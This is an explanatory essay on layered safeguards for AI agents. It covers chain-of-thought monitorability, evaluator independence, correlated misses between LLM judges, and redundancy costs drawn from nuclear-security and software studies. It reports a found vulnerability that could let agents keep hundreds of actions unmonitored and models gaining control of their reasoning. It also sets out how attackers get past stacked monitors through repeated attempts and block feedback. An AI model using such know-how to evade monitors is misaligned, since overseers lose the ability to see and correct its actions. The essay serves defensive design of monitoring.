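Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't fully isolate it, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the output. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading it. An earlier OpenAI evaluation found that reinforcement learning, at the largest scale then in use, did not seem to make models meaningfully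 harder to monitor.

The two results are compatible because the earlier work measured how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour, while Pachocki and colleagues measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder, which they call imperfect proxies. A model may get better at controlling its reasoning without using that ability to hide anything. A developer therefore has to keep measuring how well the monitor works instead of assuming that the rule for graders protects it.

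### Separate teams and outside evaluators

In the invented stack, Team 2 wrote the instructions for both judges. Handing judge B to another team helps only if that team also writes its own instructions and test cases. If it reuses Team 2's, it also takes on anything Team 2 overlooked.

Pressure can spread in the same way. If the manager responsible for a product's launch date also sets the safety team's budget and decides its promotions, one late product can weaken every safeguard the team runs. A company can instead give the team a budget that product managers can't cut, authority to pause a release, and a reporting line to the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review whether a model's protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision.

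A record of releases that the safety team delayed against a product manager's wishes is better evidence that such arrangements work than an organisation chart, which can't show whether they do. The company can also hold an unannounced drill in which the safety team orders a pause, and note how long it takes and whose consent the team needs. Independence can fade as people get used to working together. The Delegation Risk Framework notes that accounting firms have to rotate audit partners every five to seven years for this reason.

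Outside evaluators don't work for the company they evaluate, but they depend on it for access. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers saw internal code and documents, worked under escort, and used OpenAI's devices. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

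In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what employees say |
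| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through models' internal activity | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messages and can speak only to certain people, and none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat.

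The publication terms are better than in the summer in at least one respect, since they allow Apollo to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But an evaluator that gets its scope and evidence from the company is much like a reviewer who reads only the author's summary. The four evaluators also mostly ask different questions, so if one misses something, the others may never look for it.

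When many companies hire the same evaluator, they also risk all missing the same flaw. Suppose that four developers have the same flaw, and that any evaluator has a 10% chance of overlooking it. If they hire four evaluators who work independently, the chance that all four miss the flaw is 0.01%. If they all hire one evaluator, who uses the same tests each time, the chance is 10%, a thousand times higher. Each developer's own chance of having an unnoticed flaw is 10% in both cases, so no single developer has a reason to object to sharing an evaluator.

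The four companies that used Irregular's test environment shared a supplier of this kind. Sharing it also had an advantage, because Irregular could tell OpenAI about related incidents elsewhere. Developers could hire different evaluators and still get such warnings by requiring the evaluators to exchange them.

Hiring different firms doesn't guarantee different findings, because evaluators recruit from the same small field, sometimes from the companies they assess. Commercial ties can also be close. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. To measure how independent the evaluators are, a regulator or a group of developers could plant the same flaws in several test systems, give each evaluator one system without disclosing the flaws, and count the flaws that all of them miss.

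## What independence costs, and when one better safeguard is preferable

A designer who can make only one change must choose between adding a second safeguard and improving the first. Let *p* be the first safeguard's miss rate and *q* the probability that the second misses a case the first has missed. Adding the second lowers the miss rate from *p* to *p*·*q*. To match that alone, the first safeguard would have to catch a fraction 1 − *q* of the cases it now misses.

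In Yang's test, Opus missed 59 of 560 harmful actions. Haiku missed 29 of those 59, so *q* is 0.49, and the rule layer missed seven, so *q* is 0.12. An improved Opus would have to catch 30 of the 59 actions to match adding Haiku, and 52 to match adding the rule layer.

For two safeguards with the same miss rate, dividing the formula for joint misses by *p* gives

*q* = *p* + φ(1 − *p*).

If two judges are equally good, the share of the first one's misses that the second also misses is never less than φ, the correlation between their misses. With a φ of 0.4, the second judge can catch at most 60% of the first one's misses, however good they both are.

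Yang's counts also show how quickly adding more safeguards can stop helping. The table gives the number of harmful actions missed if a referral to a human stops the action, and the number missed if it doesn't.

| Safeguards | Missed if referrals stop the action | Missed if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59 | 61 |
| Opus and Haiku | 29 | 35 |
| Opus, Haiku and Sonnet | 26 | 32 |
| Opus and the rule layer | 7 | 7 |
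| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 55 |
| GPT-5.5 and the rule layer | 2 | 10 |
| All five | 2 | 2 |

A third Claude judge removes only three more misses. If human reviewers reliably stop the actions referred to them, GPT-5.5 alone does almost as well as Opus with the rule layer. Under the same assumption, adding all three Claude judges to GPT-5.5 and the rule layer catches nothing more, but could cause as many as 38 additional false alarms among the 379 harmless actions.

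Changing a single judge can help as much as adding another. Sonnet 4.6 alone missed 21 actions in one run, fewer than Opus and Haiku missed together, but it wrongly flagged 76 harmless actions, or 20%. In an earlier run, recorded as the same version and using instructions that listed example threats, it missed 38 and wrongly flagged six. An operator should therefore try different versions and instructions for the first judge before adding a second.

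### What a second safeguard costs

Producing N independent versions of a program costs roughly N times as much as producing one, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), although language models have made each version much cheaper. A second judge also adds expense and delay to every action it reads. If it takes two seconds per verdict, an agent that performs 200 actions one after another finishes almost seven minutes later. Running both judges at the same time avoids most of the delay but not the expense.

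More safeguards also need more maintenance. If five safeguards each change four times a year, recounting joint misses after every update takes 20 rounds of testing a year.

Each safeguard also gives attackers something else to attack. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) analyses a motor controller that receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and acts on the majority. An attacker has to break two channels to make the controller accept a false reading, but only one to learn what the readings are.

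Suppose each encryption product has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker knows. If all three channels use the same product, the attacker has a 1% chance of reading the messages and the same chance of forging a majority. With three products whose flaws are independent, the chance of forgery falls to 0.03%, but the chance of reading at least one channel rises to almost 3%. Gashi and colleagues still consider different products generally desirable for highly critical uses. An operator who uses judges from three companies faces a similar trade-off, because all three receive the agent's logs and a leak at any one exposes them.

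A judge that doesn't see other people's accounts of a case can also miss useful context. Yang had a DeepSeek judge review actions with and without their human-written descriptions. On the cloud collection, it wrongly flagged 13 of 58 harmless actions without the descriptions and 5 with them. On the larger 630-case collection, the descriptions made almost no difference. These descriptions were honest, but an agent that intends harm could write misleading ones. Having the judge record a verdict before it sees the description recovers some of the lost context and keeps the first opinion independent.

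An operator who insists on a different kind of safeguard may have to accept a weaker one. In a stack, a weak safeguard can't cancel a warning from another, so its main drawbacks are expense and false alarms.

### Why overlapping false alarms help

If two safeguards each wrongly block 5% of harmless cases, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With φ now standing for the correlation between their false alarms, the total is

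9.75% − φ × 4.75%.

The best pair of safeguards therefore differs on harmful cases and agrees on harmless ones.

Yang found that the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge had more correlated false alarms (φ = 0.31) than misses (φ of about 0.06). Each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Six of these were the same, mostly commands that look like data theft or probing, so together they flagged 28 harmless actions instead of the 33 expected if their false alarms were independent. With only six shared cases, this may not hold elsewhere.

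False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and 100 are harmful. With Yang's miss rates, adding Haiku to Opus would catch about five more harmful actions a day. If each judge wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, independently of the other, adding Haiku would also block about 4,700 more harmless actions a day, or nearly 900 for each extra harmful action caught. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the assembled stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests.

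People whom safeguards interrupt too often may work around them. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, observes that dedicated workers prop open locked doors and post complicated passwords in plain view because the rules stop them from doing their jobs. In an AI system, staff might approve every alert without reading it. Adding a second safeguard that does well in a test could then make the safeguards as a whole less effective in practice.

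### How more guards can make a site less secure

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding them could backfire through common-mode error, neglect of duty and overcompensation.

A common-mode error is a fault in one component that defeats all the others. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, illustrates this with aircraft engines. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one of its engines. On each flight, each engine has a one in a thousand chance of stopping and a one in a million chance of starting a fire that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, about one flight in a thousand ends in disaster. A second engine lowers this to about three in a million. A third leaves it almost unchanged, because the extra risk of fire cancels the benefit, and a fourth raises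 it to about four in a million.

A safeguard can itself cause harm, as when a guard helps the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, though this doesn't show how many thefts guards prevented. For AI safeguards, the danger depends on their permissions. A judge that can only return a verdict is unlikely to harm the rest of the stack, but one with an administrator's password could give an attacker control of it.

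Neglect of duty, or shirking, happens when people take less care because they expect others to catch what they miss. Norman suspects that it played a part in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in reviews, yet nobody noticed that some switches were apparently upside down. The case is consistent with shirking but doesn't prove it, since a smaller group of reviewers might have missed the switches too.

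*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much Sagan's conclusion depends on the assumed amount of shirking. Both Sagan's and Bunn's models start with one guard who has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. In Sagan's model, each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies every guard's chance by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, if their failures are otherwise independent.

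| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's model, two guards are the best number and six are useless. With a multiplier of 0.85, the best number is five, and with 0.95, extra guards soon add little but do no harm. Bunn argues that reasoning alone can't determine which curve is right.

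Bunn also gives reasons why more guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might persuade them to stay. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one insider to cause a disaster. But interviews suggest that some plants lowered their hiring standards and overworked their guards when they expanded security after 2001.

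Bunn recommends mock attacks to collect evidence, but guards know when these exercises take place, so they may shirk less than usual. To find out whether human reviewers shirk, an operator could insert known harmful cases into ordinary work and vary whether the reviewers think someone else will check the same cases. The same test would work for a language model if the operator varied whether its instructions mention a later reviewer. A rule filter works the same way whether or not another safeguard exists, but the people who maintain it can become less careful when there is one.

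Overcompensation means taking more risk because a system seems safer. Suppose an operator adds Haiku to Opus and, assuming the two models' misses are independent, expects about a tenth of Opus's misses to remain. The operator then lets the agent take five times as many risky actions, expecting harm to still fall by almost half. In fact, about half of the misses remain, so harm rises to about two and a half times its earlier level. When Anthropic ran security tests that were supposed to be isolated, it relied on that isolation and switched off its classifiers and monitoring.

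Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three problems. In the model, managers hire guards until security seems adequate, while the capacity to supervise those guards stays fixed. Security improves at first, then falls as infiltration becomes easier, and managers respond by hiring still more guards. Shirking makes this worse. Overcompensation doesn't cause a decline on its own, but it leaves the site more vulnerable to common-mode errors. The decline depends on supervision capacity staying fixed, so the simulation shows how hiring more guards could reduce security, but not how often it does.

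Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to check how a new safeguard affects existing ones and the people who rely on them, but not to reject new safeguards in general. Bunn notes that Sagan doesn't recommend against hiring more guards.

### Several ordinary programs or one good one

Software engineers have debated the same choice. In 1997, Hatton argued that taking a vote among three programs of ordinary quality may be a cheaper way to reach a reliability target than writing one excellent program, and that the advantage grows as the target becomes stricter. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini tested this claim on data from earlier experiments in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000).

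In Knight and Leveson's experiment, an average program failed 19 times as often as an average majority vote of three programs, so one good program would have to be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to match the vote. Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs one at a time. The ratio fell to seven after they removed four programs, but later rose as high as 92. Despite the fluctuations, the results broadly support Hatton's argument.

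The NASA-led experiment suggests that voting helps less when the programs are more reliable. It tested programs under six sets of conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. When the average program failed about 6,400 times in a million, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 64. When the average program failed only 38 times in a million, voting cut the rate by a factor of about two, so a single program that was twice as reliable would have done about as well.

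Neither experiment was designed to study how the benefit of voting changes as programs improve, which Littlewood and colleagues accept as a weakness of their comparison. They conclude that diversity may become more or less valuable as programs get better, and that it's hard to predict which. Cheap AI-written code doesn't settle the question either, because in Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, a vote among three programs cut failures only about threefold.

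### Many weak safeguards against an intelligent attacker

Another argument against layers is that they work better against accidents than against attacks. An attacker who is far more capable than any of the safeguards may get past ten of them almost as easily as one, so the money might be better spent on a single strong safeguard. The usual reply is that nobody can be sure a strong safeguard has no flaws. Even a weak layer can delay an attacker, raise an alarm or make an attack more expensive.

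Which argument is stronger depends largely on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past every safeguard. An attacker with 500 attempts is about 99% likely to succeed at least once. If the operator shuts the attacker out after the first blocked attempt, the chance stays at 1%.

The value of a second safeguard also depends on what the attacker learns from a failed attempt. Suppose it takes about 1,000 attempts to find a disguise that gets past one safeguard, and the attacker can combine two disguises without spoiling either. The attacker can then defeat two safeguards in about 2,000 attempts if the system reveals which one blocked each attempt, but may need a million if it reveals only that the action was blocked. An operator can get more protection from the same safeguards by returning a single verdict and limiting repeated attempts.

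Some attackers can search without risk. In Gashi and colleagues' example, the motor controller's encryption keys never change, so an attacker can record a few messages and spend years looking for the keys elsewhere. Using different keys on each channel increases the work needed to forge a majority, but it doesn't make up for seriously weak encryption, which the operator should fix first.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the main objection to redundancy in security is that anyone who can defeat one system can defeat a second copy of it. This is a strong argument against copies but a weaker one against two different safeguards, and it doesn't apply to accidents or honest mistakes by an agent.

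### Is it pointless to measure correlation?

A stronger objection is that a capable adversary will look for weaknesses the safeguards share, so a correlation measured on ordinary cases doesn't show how likely both are to fail under attack. Even if only one harmful action in a million gets past both safeguards, the adversary may find it and use it every time.

This does show that a φ like Yang's, measured without an adaptive attacker, is not a guarantee. Alotaibi and Ahmed go further and say that an operator who has tested each safeguard only on its own has not measured the robustness of the stack.

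But the objection depends on the safeguards sharing a weakness, and joint testing is one way to find it. The 29 harmful actions that Opus and Haiku both missed are more useful to an operator than the two judges' φ of 0.43. If several of them involve the same kind of command, the operator can write a rule for it or give one judge information that the other lacks, so that an attacker has to find a different weakness.

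The objection is strongest against a perfect adversary, which always finds a gap if there is one. All that matters then is whether any harmful action can get past every safeguard, not how often each safeguard misses. Different safeguards can still help, because each may block some actions that the others would allow. For example, if a small verified program blocks every deletion outside one folder, an adversary that persuades the judges to allow such a deletion still can't get it past the program.

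Real attackers do better than random chance but are not perfect, so an operator needs both joint tests on ordinary cases and attacks on the full stack of safeguards. The joint tests show where accidents get through and suggest shared causes. Neither kind of test can prove that no gap remains. Fixing a shared cause still makes the next attack harder, even if the new correlation is no more reliable as a guarantee than the old one.

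### Choosing between the remedies

Diversifying makes most sense when the joint misses fall into recognisable groups that another mechanism can catch. Littlewood and Strigini call the best version of this "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Their example is redundant hardware whose parts are most reliable at different temperatures. The new safeguard also has to work well in the field where the operator will use it, which the rule layer did not do on Yang's cloud collection.

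If two safeguards fail together because of an outage, a stolen password or a misleading summary, the operator should separate them. A second account or direct access to the log can be enough, without adding a new safeguard. Separation won't help if both safeguards have the evidence they need and still make the same mistake.

Strengthening one safeguard is better than adding a second when it would prevent as many misses with fewer resources. That is most likely when the available backups are closely related to the first safeguard, when false alarms are burdensome, or when the task is simple enough for a program that engineers can verify. If every safeguard depends on the same log, improving the log may help more than adding or improving a safeguard.

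Sometimes the remaining dependence is impractical to remove, or there is only one source of evidence. The operator can accept the entanglement, provided they base the agent's limits on measured joint misses instead of multiplied miss rates. Suppose an agent attempts five harmful actions a month, and Opus and Haiku are the only safeguards. Multiplying their miss rates gives an estimate of one harmful action getting through about every 18 months. At 7.4%, the upper end of Yang's 95% interval, one gets through about every three months. If the operator can't tolerate that, the agent needs fewer permissions, or a human has to approve its most dangerous actions.
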